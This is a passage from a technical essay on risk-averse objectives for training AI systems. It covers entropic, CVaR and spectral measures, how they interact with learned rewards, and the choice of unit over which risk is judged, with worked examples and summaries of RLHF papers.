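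Self-reports are therefore a sensible way to sort users into broad classes, but separating v from u still requires questions about differences and questions about lotteries. The designer can make the lottery questions more reliable by using outcomes from the agent's own field, stating the odds and replacing "name your price" with a series of simple choices. Abdellaoui and colleagues first found a range of FF 4,000 that contained each student's answer, then halved it repeatedly by asking which of two options the student preferred. When the researchers repeated one of these choices, students gave the same answer at least 92% of the time. This shows that the answers were consistent within a single interview, which is weaker evidence than showing that they predict behaviour. To test whether they do, the designer can compare the measured curves with choices people have actually made, if there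 is a record of what they turned down and what they thought the odds were.

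## Choosing a risk-sensitive training objective

When the learned reward is closer to v than to u, risk aversion has to be added, either by applying a curve to the scores or by using an objective that gives bad results extra weight. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly use entropic objectives, CVaR and other spectral measures.

### The main objectives

The entropic objective is

ENT(R) = −(1/a) ln E[exp(−aR)]

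Here E is the average over whatever is uncertain, and the positive number a sets the degree of risk aversion. When a is close to zero, the result is close to the plain average, and as a grows, it approaches the worst possible reward. The result is the certainty equivalent for someone with the exponential (CARA) utility described earlier, with R in place of wealth.

CVaR is the average reward over the worst fraction α of cases. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give the usual formula:

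CVaR(R) = the maximum over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − R, 0)] }

The best b is the cut-off between the worst fraction α of cases and the rest. For example, if the reward is 3 with 80% probability and 0 otherwise, and α = 0.5, the worst half of cases consists of the 20% that yield 0 and another 30% that yield 3, so the cut-off is 3. The formula gives 3 − 2 × 0.2 × 3 = 1.8, which is the average of the worst half.

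For a spectral measure, we line up the possible results from worst to best and give each position q between 0 and 1 a weight φ(q):

∫₀¹ Q(q) φ(q) dq

Q(q) is the reward at quantile q, so one case in ten falls below Q(0.1). The objective is a weighted average of these rewards, with weights that average 1 and never rise as the reward rises. Equal weights give the plain average. Weights of 1/α on the worst fraction α of cases, and zero on the rest, give conditional value at risk (CVaR).

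*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lists several other weightings, including linear and power weights, defined for costs, where high numbers are bad. For rewards, the linear weights become 2(1 − q), which gives Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², and the power weights correspond to r(p) = p^m. In general, φ(q) is the slope of r at 1 − q, so a spectral measure applied to v is risk-weighted expected utility with a convex risk function.

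### Which objectives can move into the reward

The entropic objective ranks policies (a policy is a system's whole way of choosing what to do) in the same order as the plain average of a transformed reward. The transformation replaces each score R with 1 − exp(−aR). If A is the average of the new scores, the entropic value is −(1/a) ln(1 − A), which rises whenever A rises. A designer can therefore put all of this risk aversion in the reward and train on the plain average. A design that uses both an exponential reward and an entropic objective applies the same kind of risk aversion twice.

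Moving the curve into the reward also makes training simpler. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) note in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that an average of transformed scores can be estimated from a sample without bias, while most risk measures cannot. But the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model can affect the two versions differently, because the logarithm changes how much reward offsets a given amount of penalty. The designer therefore has to retune the penalty's weight.

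CVaR can't be reproduced by changing the reward and maximizing its expectation. At the worst 50%, an 80% chance of 3 (otherwise 0) has a CVaR of 1.8, while a sure reward of 1 has a CVaR of 1, so the gamble ranks higher. If each is mixed half-and-half with a sure 0, the gamble becomes a 40% chance of 3 and the sure reward becomes a 50% chance of 1. The worst half of each is then all zeros, so they tie. An expected reward that ranked the gamble higher before the mixing would still rank it higher afterward.

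No transformed reward f allows this. If the gamble is better at first, then

0.8f(3) + 0.2f(0) > f(1)

and halving both sides and adding 0.5f(0) gives

0.4f(3) + 0.6f(0) > 0.5f(1) + 0.5f(0)

so the gamble must still be better after the mixing. If the original options keep a 60% share instead of 50%, CVaR even reverses their order. The gamble becomes a 48% chance of 3, whose worst half is still all zeros, while the sure reward becomes a 60% chance of 1, with a CVaR of 0.2. Like the Allais choices, this violates the independence axiom.

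The formula for CVaR shows why the attempt fails. For any fixed cut-off b, the expression in braces is the average of a transformed reward that ignores differences above b. But the best cut-off depends on the policy, so the transformation would have to change as the policy changed during training.

The other spectral measures, except the plain average, can't be built into the reward either. Adding 10 to every reward adds 10 to a spectral measure, and doubling every reward doubles it, so neither change affects the measure's rankings. Among averages of transformed rewards, only those with linear or exponential transformations keep the same rankings when a constant is added to every reward, as in Alaoui and Penta's argument. Doubling the rewards can change the rankings under an exponential transformation, which leaves only the linear ones.

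We can tune each objective to reproduce the concert-goer's 75% threshold for giving up the balcony seat:

| Objective | Chance of Best needed, scores on v | Chance of Best needed, scores on u | Value of a coin flip between Middle and Best, on v | Equals a transformed reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Entropic, a = 1.36 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | Yes |
| CVaR, worst 62.5% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.68 | No |
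| Spectral, r(p) = p^1.776 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.72 | No |

All three cautious objectives double-count by roughly the same amount when the scores are already on u, but they disagree about the coin flip.

CVaR is an odd model of most people's caution. When computed over the worst 62.5% of cases, it gives a 37% chance of the front row the same value as certainly missing the concert, because all of those cases end without a ticket. The concert-goer would presumably pay something for that chance. A designer who wants to copy people's attitude to risk will usually do better with the entropic objective or a smoother spectral measure.

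A different weakness of the entropic objective is that the effect of a depends on the unit of the scores. The raw Bradley-Terry scores in the earlier example were 2.94 for Middle and 5.89 for Best. With a = 1.36, an agent would require a 98% chance of the front row on those scores, but only 66% if they were rescaled so that Best is 1. CVaR gives the same choices in both cases, because rescaling the scores doesn't change which results are in the worst fraction.

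### Three reasons for a risk-averse objective

Someone might choose a risk-averse objective to copy the raters' own attitude to risk, to allow for errors in the learned reward, or to prevent rare bad outputs. The right setting depends on which of these is the goal.

To copy the raters' attitude to risk, the designer needs scores on v and a curve or risk function fitted to the raters' choices between gambles. Of the three purposes, only this one allows the designer to count that attitude twice, since the other two don't involve copying it.

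Doubt about the reward is different because it can exist even when the outcome is certain. Suppose the ticket agent is sure to get whichever seat it tries to buy. The balcony scores 0.60, but the reward model has seen few comparisons involving the front row, so the front row's score is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. An agent that maximises the average score, which is 1 for the front row, buys that seat. CVaR over the worst half of the front row's possible scores is 0.5, so a cautious agent buys the balcony seat. Once more comparisons have shown that the front row's score is close to 1, the cautious agent should buy the front row instead. This kind of caution should shrink as evidence accumulates, but measuring a person's dislike of gambling more precisely doesn't make it go away.

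A risk-sensitive objective must also be applied to the right distribution, because caution about outcomes does not protect against a wrong reward and can make the error worse. Ni and Lai explain that CVaR can give a single case up to 1/α times its normal weight, so when the objective averages over the worst 10% of outcomes, a mistaken score on a bad trajectory can count ten times as much. They studied an agent that learns from comparisons, some of which an adversary has reversed. In their upper bound on the agent's total loss, the part due to ordinary noise grows with 1/√α and the part due to reversed comparisons grows with 1/α. Moving from the plain average to the worst 10% therefore multiplies these parts by about 3 and 10, respectively. They correct for this in the reward estimate by giving less weight to comparisons about which the current estimate is most uncertain.

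Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, argue that even a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk when a model receives billions of queries. In this case, the degree of risk aversion depends on how much average quality the developer will give up to prevent a given harm, which can't be inferred from people's choices about their own gambles.

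An ordinary CVaR objective, such as the average score of the worst tenth of outputs, may do little about very rare failures. Suppose one output in a million scores 100 points below all the others. It lowers the overall average by 0.0001 and the average of the worst tenth by 0.001, so removing it would barely improve either objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning also has to sample a bad output before it can directly lower that output's probability, and such samples become rarer as training succeeds.

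Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second model to find low-scoring outputs that the first might still produce, and add a training term that makes those outputs less likely. They tested this method, RePULSe, on a small language model with one prompt, continuations of at most two tokens (words or parts of words) and a list of words to avoid, mostly swear words. With ordinary methods, the total probability of the listed words fell quickly but then levelled off. RePULSe continued to reduce it, with almost the same average reward. The researchers could calculate this probability exactly because the setting was so small, but that also makes it very unlike a deployed chatbot. They note that methods aimed at rare failures usually lower average performance.

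### When the uncertainty is about the reward

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, built a method for doubt about the reward. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate how likely each recorded trajectory is to beat an average one. The estimate is a probability distribution that gets narrower as the trajectory appears in more comparisons.
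2. Train a reward model that gives a range of possible rewards for each step, using these distributions.
3. Train a policy to maximize CVaR over the resulting range of total rewards.

In a simulated task, a four-legged robot had to reach a destination on a route with a risky region in the middle. The researchers compared the full method, which optimizes CVaR, with a version that used the same kind of reward model but maximized the average. As we would expect from a cautious objective, CVaR lowered the average total reward from −1,768 to −1,896 but raised the average of the worst tenth of runs from −2,635 to −2,215. It also cut the time spent in the risky region from 53 steps to 22.

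The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty about the reward, however. The risky region also added random noise to the robot's movements, so the range of total rewards reflected uncertainty about both the reward and where the robot would end up. The researchers also generated the artificial preferences partly from how many risky steps each trajectory contained, so the learned reward may already have penalized entering the region before CVaR added more caution. Xu and colleagues don't test how much of the improvement came from each source.

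They also trained two language models on comparisons in which the safer answer took priority, and found that the method reduced harmful answers compared with ordinary RLHF. They attribute this to harmful sentences being rare in the data, which makes the reward model's estimates for them uncertain and leads the cautious policy to avoid them. The benefit depends on unusual answers being bad. The same objective would also discourage an unusual but excellent answer, because its estimated reward would be equally uncertain.

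### When the uncertainty is about the system's outputs

Most risk-sensitive methods for language models assume that the reward is correct and apply risk aversion to the distribution of scores the model's answers receive. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) is an early example. In each round, the language model answers a batch of prompts, a fixed model scores the answers, and training uses only the lowest-scoring share. That share starts as the whole batch and shrinks gradually, so that the language model can first learn from its successes.

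One task was to finish a film review in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, GPT-2 trained in this way averaged a sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 for ordinary RLHF. Results varied widely between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.51 and 0.37. The gain was more consistent on a second task, continuing toxic comments without toxicity, where the score rose from 1.69 to 2.06. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews.

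In this method, both the prompt and the answer vary, so a low score may come from a hostile prompt or from a model that happened to answer an easy one poorly. The reported scores are averages over difficult prompts, so they are good evidence that the model handles such prompts better. They don't measure how often a user who sends a particular prompt will get an unusually bad answer.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate the two by sampling several answers to each prompt, calculating CVaR over those answers, and then averaging over prompts. Their model also takes α as an input, so a user can change the level of caution without retraining. A small additional network learns the cut-off b.

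They trained the adjustable model at five levels of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at levels in between. The table compares it with models that the researchers trained at a single level using the method of Chaudhary and colleagues. Higher scores are better, and the harm and review scores are on different scales:

| Model | Avoiding harm: worst 20% of answers | Avoiding harm: worst 80% | Positive reviews: worst 20% | Positive reviews: worst 80% |
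|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

In the harm task, the more cautious of the two fixed models did better even when the test covered the worst 80% of answers, so caution did not visibly hurt its results on this measure. On film reviews, it seems to have lost some general quality, but the standard deviations were around 0.25, too large for a firm conclusion. The untrained model, when simply told to be cautious, scored only 0.98 on the worst 20% of answers in the harm task. These results are for a very small model with 70 million parameters, although Liu and colleagues also tested larger ones.

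Chittepu and colleagues start from Safe RLHF, which learns a reward for helpfulness and a separate cost for harm, and keeps the average cost below a limit. They replace the limit with a comparison between the cost distributions of the trained model and the starting model, each pooled over prompts and answers. Their ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, where the trained model is no more likely than the starting model to exceed any given cost.

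Anyone who wants lower costs would accept a strictly dominant change, whatever their attitude to risk, so strict dominance expresses no risk aversion and can't double-count any. But it is hard to train for directly, so Chittepu and colleagues require only that improvements across the distribution add up to a set amount, with more weight on the worst cases if desired. These weights reintroduce a risk attitude. The requirement also allows costs to rise in one part of the distribution if they fall enough elsewhere, though they say such increases typically approach zero by the end of training.

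The learned cost model classified 55% of the starting model's answers as safe. This share rose to 93% with Safe RLHF, 92% with the new method using equal weights, and 97% with CVaR weights. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version had lower costs in the worst cases but a higher average cost, and its answers scored lower on the learned reward for helpfulness. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that none of the models had trained on, a separate language model rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%. Most of the safety improvement therefore came from having any constraint on harm, and the extra weight on the worst cases made a modest difference.

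### When the uncertainty exists only in training

Some methods apply a risk measure to randomness that users will never face. Horwitz and colleagues study a form of training in which two copies of a model compete to give the answer people would prefer. The payoff is the probability of winning a comparison, and the uncertainty is about which answer the other copy will give.

Suppose one answer always beats half of the opponent's answers and always loses to the other half, while another has an even chance against each of them. Both win 50% of the time, but a risk-averse objective favours the second. Favouring such answers may make a model more reliable, but it isn't a preference about outcomes, because the user sees only one answer and has no opponent. A rater's attitude to gambles with money or health therefore gives no guidance on how risk-averse to make this objective.

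The method can also apply risk aversion to prompts, to the pairs of answers used in training or to differences between annotators. Horwitz and colleagues show that risk aversion over prompts or training pairs affects how training proceeds but not the ideal policy for each prompt, whereas risk aversion over opponents or annotators changes that policy. In their experiments, the risk-averse models won more safety comparisons, with no statistically significant drop in how often people would prefer them.

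In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply risk aversion to each token the model writes. They modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. At each step, they measure how much less likely the trained model is to choose the tokens that the starting model might have chosen next. They apply CVaR or the entropic objective to this drift and add up the results over the answer. Judging risk step by step can lead to different choices than judging it over a whole episode, as the next section explains.

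On AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of chatbot answers, the better version of the method had a length-corrected win rate of 55.7%. A similar token-by-token method without a risk measure scored 52.2%, and ordinary DPO scored 44.7%. The gap between the first two scores is more informative because it comes closer to isolating the effect of the risk measure. It suggests a small benefit from controlling drift more tightly, which is a precaution against training going wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model's advice suits people's attitude to risk.

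### Methods that penalize uneven scores

Some papers describe a method as risk-sensitive although it involves no chance. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, train models on several criteria at once, such as the accuracy and completeness of a medical answer. They first standardize the scores, and then combine an answer's scores Z₁ to Z_M using

−(1/k) ln[(exp(−kZ₁) + … + exp(−kZ_M)) / M]

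This has the same form as the entropic objective, with criteria in place of possible outcomes. It favours answers that do reasonably well on every criterion over answers that do very well on one and badly on another.

For example, suppose there are two criteria and k = 1. An answer that is certain to score 1 on one criterion and −1 on the other receives −0.43, although its plain average is 0. Now suppose a model is equally likely to give an answer that scores 1 on both criteria or one that scores −1 on both. The formula gives these answers 1 and −1, which average 0, the same as for an answer that is certain to score 0 on both. The method therefore penalizes uneven scores across criteria even when they are certain, but does not penalize uncertainty about whether the answer will be good or bad.

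The approach improved performance. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, the largest model scored 0.254 at its best point in training, compared with 0.207 under a similar method that averaged the criteria. At the end of training, the scores were 0.217 and 0.042. This is evidence that averaging criteria can let a model neglect some of them, but it isn't evidence for or against adding risk aversion.

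In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) also wanted to stop high scores on one criterion from hiding low scores on another, but their solution does affect gambles. They transform the harmlessness score before adding it to the helpfulness score. In the version they selected, scores below zero count double, and a score x above zero becomes ln(1 + x). Training then maximizes the average as usual.

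Suppose a model's answers have an even chance of scoring 1 or −1 on harmlessness. Without the transformation, this gamble is worth the same as always scoring 0. With it, the gamble is worth (0.69 − 2)/2 = −0.65, so the model should prefer the certain 0. The designer has made the reward risk-averse about the model's own answers, perhaps unintentionally. Adding CVaR over those answers would apply caution to the same risk twice, even if the original raters had never considered that risk.

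In tests with a language model as the judge, the transformed version won 75% of the decided comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Removing the double penalty for low scores made the model much less helpful, because it began to avoid answering. Removing the logarithm made little difference.

### What the reward already contains

None of these methods tests what risk attitude the learned reward already contains. Zhang and colleagues come close when they list, as one risk in training on human preferences, that people don't judge uncertain events by expected value, but they set it aside to focus on risks that arise during training. Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain that a concave utility function represents risk aversion, yet they choose their curve by searching for the settings with the best win rates.

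The omission probably did little harm in some of the experiments. A classifier that scores the tone of a finished film review does not reflect any attitude to risk, so using CVaR over the model's answers adds new caution. Human comparisons of harmfulness are less straightforward, because someone who marks down instructions for a dangerous activity may be thinking about a small chance of serious injury. In that case, the cost model already reflects some caution about consequences.

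An objective that then gives extra weight to the highest-cost answers adds caution about a different source of chance, the model's choice of answer. This isn't double-counting, but it can make the whole system more cautious than the raters would be, as the earlier example with two answers showed. To check, a designer would need to know how much of a high cost comes from the severity of the harm and how much from the rater's reluctance to take the risk, and comparisons of finished answers don't record either.

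## Choosing the unit over which risk is judged

A risk-averse objective is applied to a distribution of results, so the designer has to choose the unit whose results are judged. The unit could be a single step (one action or one token of text), a response, a whole task, or everything a system and its copies ever do. The same risk attitude leads to different behaviour in each case. Someone who turns down one favourable coin flip may accept a hundred, because over a hundred flips they will almost certainly come out ahead.

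### Step rewards and totals

Suppose an agent has a task with two steps, each of which gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Under the first plan, exactly one step succeeds, and a coin flip decides which. Under the second, a coin flip decides whether both succeed or neither does. An agent that is risk-averse about the total reward should prefer the first plan. If its utility is the square root of the total, the first plan has an expected utility of √1 = 1, and the second has 0.5 × √2 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.71.

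Adding up separate rewards for each step can't represent this preference. The average total depends on how likely each step is to succeed, not on whether the steps succeed together. Each step succeeds half the time under both plans, so the average total is the same whatever numbers the designer assigns to success and failure.

Applying a concave function to each step's reward makes the agent dislike uneven rewards across steps. Suppose one plan is certain to earn 4 in the first step and 0 in the second, while another is certain to earn 1.5 in each. If we take the square root of each step's reward before adding, the uneven plan scores 2 and the even one scores about 2.45. The agent therefore chooses the even plan, although its total reward is 3 rather than 4 and neither plan involves any risk.

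In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study rewards that depend only on the current state and action, which they call Markovian. Later rewards count for less in the total, by a factor γ per step. They prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank every possible course of events in the same order by total, then one total equals the other times a positive constant, plus another constant. No Markovian reward can therefore have a total that is one of the standard risk-averse utilities (exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic) of another's total. The condition on γ excludes few cases, since designers typically set it to 0.9 or more.

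Intuitively, an agent can always maximize a sum of Markovian rewards by choosing actions based only on its current state, whereas a risk-averse agent's best choice may depend on how much it has already earned. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones that training does find. If a designer only needs one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some Markovian reward is enough.

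Skalse and Abate's result has an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one route leads to each state. The state then records the agent's history, and the designer can build any curve into the reward. They think this is of little use because the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward wouldn't carry over to another one. But a designer can often get the same effect by showing the agent its running total. In the two-step example, the agent could earn √1 − √0 = 1 for a first success and √2 − √1, or about 0.41, for a second. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the square root of the total.

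A chatbot's response also has this tree structure, because the text so far records every earlier token. A reward model that scores only the finished response can apply any curve to its score. The limitation matters most for agents that collect rewards along the way and keep no record of them.

### Nested and static objectives

There are two ways to apply a risk measure such as CVaR to a task with many steps. A static objective applies it once, to the distribution of total reward as seen from the start. A nested objective applies it at every step, working backwards from the end and valuing each situation by applying the measure to the possible values of the next one.

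Static and nested CVaR can differ greatly. Suppose an agent flips ten fair coins and earns 1 for each head, for an average of 5. Under static CVaR over the worst half of cases, the ten flips are worth 3.77. Under nested CVaR they are worth 0, because the worst half of outcomes for each flip is tails. The nested agent would exchange all ten flips for a certain 0.01. If it learned all ten results at once, however, it would also value them at 3.77.

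This is one reason *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) calls nested measures hard to interpret. The advantage of nested measures is that an agent can compute them one step at a time. Static measures are easier to interpret, but the best policy under them may depend on the agent's history.

Static CVaR can also cause an agent to change its plan when nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose the ticket agent must first join an online queue, with a 45% chance that the concert sells out before it reaches the front. If it gets there, it can buy the balcony seat, worth 0.60, or wait for a returned front-row ticket, worth 1, which turns up 90% of the time. CVaR over the worst half of cases gives these values:

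| When the agent calculates | Buy the balcony seat | Wait for the front row |
|---|---|---|
| Before joining the queue | 0.06 | 0 |
| At the front of the queue | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Before the agent joins the queue, the worst half of the balcony plan consists of the 45% of cases with no ticket and another 5% with a balcony seat. Waiting raises the chance of no ticket to 50.5%, so every case in its worst half ends without a ticket. The agent therefore plans to buy the balcony seat. Once it reaches the front of the queue, the concert can no longer sell out before its turn. The worst half of waiting is now 10% with no ticket and 40% with a front-row seat, so an agent that recalculates at this point will wait.

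To keep to its original plan, the agent has to remember the initial CVaR cut-off of 0.60 and ignore any gain above it. A front-row seat then counts as 0.60, the same as a balcony seat, so a guaranteed balcony seat is better than a 90% chance of the same value.

A nested objective avoids the reversal because the agent first works out what it would do at the front of the queue, then plans its earlier choices with that one fixed. Zhao and colleagues describe nested objectives as more conservative, which fits the coin flips but isn't always true. In the queue example, the nested agent waits, while the static agent plans to buy the safer seat. With the entropic objective and no discounting, the nested and static versions are equivalent, because averaging exp(−aR) in stages gives the same number as averaging it all at once.

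The algorithm RA-PbRL (Risk-Aware Preference-based Reinforcement Learning) can learn either kind of objective from comparisons. In each round the agent tries two policies and finds out which run the judge prefers. The agent never observes a reward for a single step, and many different sets of step rewards would give the same total. Zhao and colleagues therefore define both objectives using only the score of a complete run. They prove that these definitions match the usual ones whenever the score is a sum of step rewards.

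The paper also proves upper limits on the algorithm's regret, the total by which the policies it tries fall short of the best one. Under both objectives, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. For the static objective, the limit depends mainly on the size of the problem and on how heavily the risk measure weights bad cases, which for CVaR is 1/α. For the nested objective, it also depends on how rarely the agent reaches some situations. A situation that some policy reaches once in 10,000 runs can multiply part of the limit by 100, and the paper proves that in some problems no method can avoid this kind of difficulty.

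These proofs assume that the reward is linear in known features of the run and that the algorithm knows the formula linking scores to comparisons. The experiments were simulations without human judges. Still, judges in this setup see only finished runs, so either objective adds caution that their scores lack.

### One bet or a hundred

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered some colleagues. They would win $200 if a coin landed on the side they chose and lose $100 if it didn't. One colleague refused a single bet but said he would accept a hundred of them.

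A single bet gains $50 on average and loses money half the time. A hundred independent bets gain $5,000 on average, and the colleague would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer. The chance of that is about 1 in 2,300. The table gives the certainty equivalents under four objectives, treating dollars as the reward:

| Objective | One bet | 100 independent bets judged together |
|---|---|---|
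| Plain average | $50 | $5,000 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | −$25 | $4,155 |
| CVaR, worst half | −$100 | $3,806 |
| Exponential utility (CARA), a = 0.01 | −$36 | −$3,554 |

Like Samuelson's colleague, an agent that maximizes the risk-weighted or CVaR objective refuses a single bet but accepts a series of 100. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximizer can't do this if they would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach during the series. The proof starts from the last bet. Whatever the first 99 bets bring, this person would rather not take the last one, so they prefer 99 bets to 100. For the same reason they prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

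The condition about wealth matters because someone might refuse the bet now but accept it if they were richer. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, notes that economists have found examples of expected utility maximizers who reject one gamble but accept many.

Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, denies that the proof shows the colleague to be irrational. The proof relies on event-wise dominance, which says that if we can divide the possibilities into events so that a person prefers A to B given each event, they should prefer A to B overall. This is close to the sure-thing principle, which people with Allais preferences already violate. The proof also works only if we divide the possibilities by the results of the first 99 flips. If we also divide them by the result of the last flip, the colleague would rather have taken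 the last bet in the cases where he wins it. Stefánsson grants that a full defence of the colleague would also have to justify considering a single bet on its own.

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, doubts that Buchak's theory can provide this justification. People face small gambles all their lives. Someone with r(p) = p² who considers them all together and sticks to the best overall plan will accept nearly every small gamble that is favourable on average. A package of just three of Samuelson's bets is already attractive, and Thoma values a hundred at $4,004.56 (the exact value is the $4,155 in the table). The risk function therefore has almost no effect on everyday choices, although it was supposed to help explain everyday caution.

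If people may instead consider each gamble separately, the theory's advice depends on how they happen to divide up their choices. Thoma concludes that r then no longer describes a stable attitude to risk. A risk function fitted to single gambles is therefore an incomplete specification for a designer, because the same r can lead to accepting or refusing a bet, depending on whether the bet is judged alone or together with others.

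Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, agrees that repetition moves many risk-averse agents towards judging options by their average outcome, but argues that this can take a very large number of repetitions. Suppose a donor can either cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. With a square-root utility, the donor must face this choice more than 2,540 times before always gambling becomes the better plan. With a logarithmic utility, the number is about 5,060.

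Wilkinson also says that 11 repetitions are enough for someone with r(p) = p², but this appears to be a mistake. Eleven gambles together have a risk-weighted value of about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 certain ones. It takes about 320,000 repetitions by Buchak's formula. It takes so many because the gamble is only 1% better on average and nearly always cures nobody.

Repetition also makes little difference to a decision that is much larger than the others. For someone who values money linearly and has r(p) = p², Samuelson's bet is worth −$25 by itself but adds about $46 to the value of a hundred similar bets. If we multiply its stakes by 1,000, it lowers the value of the same package by about $24,600. As Wilkinson points out, having the right theory matters most for decisions with unusually high stakes, such as whether to start a war.

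### Why CARA agents escape the argument

An agent with exponential utility gives the same answer for one bet and for a hundred. With a = 0.01, the average of exp(−0.01 × result) for Samuelson's bet is

0.5 × exp(−2) + 0.5 × exp(1) = 1.427

For independent bets these averages multiply, so the average for a hundred bets is 1.427 to the power of 100. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the certainty equivalent of a hundred bets is exactly a hundred times that of one. An agent whose *a* is above about 0.0048 refuses the bet however often we offer it, and an agent whose *a* is lower accepts it every time.

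Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), partly because neither wealth nor independent gambles elsewhere affect a CARA agent's choices. A trainer therefore doesn't need to know what the agent has already received, or whether it counts the resources of other copies as its own. According to Forethought, only CARA and risk-neutral agents choose independently of such background risks.

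The long-run argument also fails for some other utility functions. For example, −exp(−0.01w) − exp(−0.02w) has absolute risk aversion that falls with wealth, yet someone with this utility refuses Samuelson's bet at every level of wealth. By Samuelson's theorem, they must also refuse any number of such bets. This contradicts Wilkinson's claim that expected utility will eventually agree with plain averaging whenever absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth.

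The drawback of CARA's consistency is that the agent in the table would pay up to $3,554 to avoid a package that loses money about once in 2,300 times. Stefánsson quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that "no sane person would reject it". Lowering a would fix this, but the agent would then accept the single bet too. If people really want to refuse one bet but accept a hundred, whatever their wealth, no CARA agent can represent them.

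### Many copies

Thousands of copies of an AI system may make similar choices at the same time, so the system can face a long run of gambles all at once. Each copy might refuse a single gamble but prefer that all the copies accept it. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that evidential decision theory implies risk neutrality in moral decisions, given plausible empirical assumptions. This theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, and one copy's decision to gamble is good evidence that the others will gamble too.

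The many-copies argument depends on the results being independent, which is a risky assumption for copies that share the same flaws. If all 100 of Samuelson's bets were decided by a single coin flip, the package would be worth −$2,500 with r(p) = p² and −$10,000 under CVaR. Both values are 100 times those for one bet, so repetition wouldn't help.

The copies' total is the right unit for judging risk only if someone bears that total. Samuelson observed that an insurance company makes its owners safer by dividing its risks among more owners, not just by insuring more ships. If a million people each took an independent bet on a chatbot's advice, their combined gain would almost certainly be close to $50 million, but about half of them would lose $100.

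An agent's lifetime can be a misleading unit too. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to stop when their resources run out. This threat can make an agent more cautious or more reckless than the person it works for would want, if that person doesn't face the same limit. The designer should therefore judge risk by what the person stands to gain or lose over time, not by whether the agent's resources last.

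### When raters judged single responses

Raters usually judge one response for one user, while the trained system may give millions of responses. Any caution in their scores concerns what could happen to that one user. Whether this caution suits the system depends on whether its responses affect different people or many of them affect the same person.

Stefánsson gives the example of a laptop warranty. Suppose a warranty costs $100 and covers a 5% chance of a $1,000 repair. Raters may reasonably prefer advice to buy it when the customer has one laptop. A firm with 100 laptops would pay $10,000 for warranties that save it $5,000 on average. If the laptops fail independently, there is only about a 1% chance that the repairs would cost more than the warranties. But an agent that uses the raters' scores to decide on one laptop at a time will buy all 100 warranties, and averaging or adding up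 the scores doesn't remove their caution.

If each response serves a different user, the designer can leave the raters' caution in the reward and maximize its plain average. If an agent makes many decisions for one client, it is better to score each result on a riskless scale, add up the scores over the whole job, and apply the client's risk attitude once to the total. The designer could instead show raters the whole set of decisions and ask them to judge it as a unit.

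Harms that could affect many users at once need separate treatment. A rater who saw one response could not account for the chance that the same flaw might appear in a million others that day. Extra caution for this reason would not count the rater's risk aversion twice. The designer has to apply it to all copies of the model together.

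## Combining the judgments of many people under risk

A deployed system takes risks on behalf of many people, and a reward model usually learns from many raters. The designer therefore has to aggregate across people as well as across possible outcomes, and can do either first. Ex ante aggregation combines each person's evaluation of the whole lottery, while ex post aggregation combines people's evaluations within each outcome and then evaluates the risk. The order makes no difference if the designer uses plain averages throughout, but it can change which option ranks highest under a risk-averse or inequality-averse rule.

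### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining people's preferences between lotteries. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out its three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The preferences of a "social observer", who ranks lotteries on everyone's behalf, satisfy them too.
- The observer follows the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between A and B, so is the observer. If someone prefers A and nobody prefers B, the observer prefers A.

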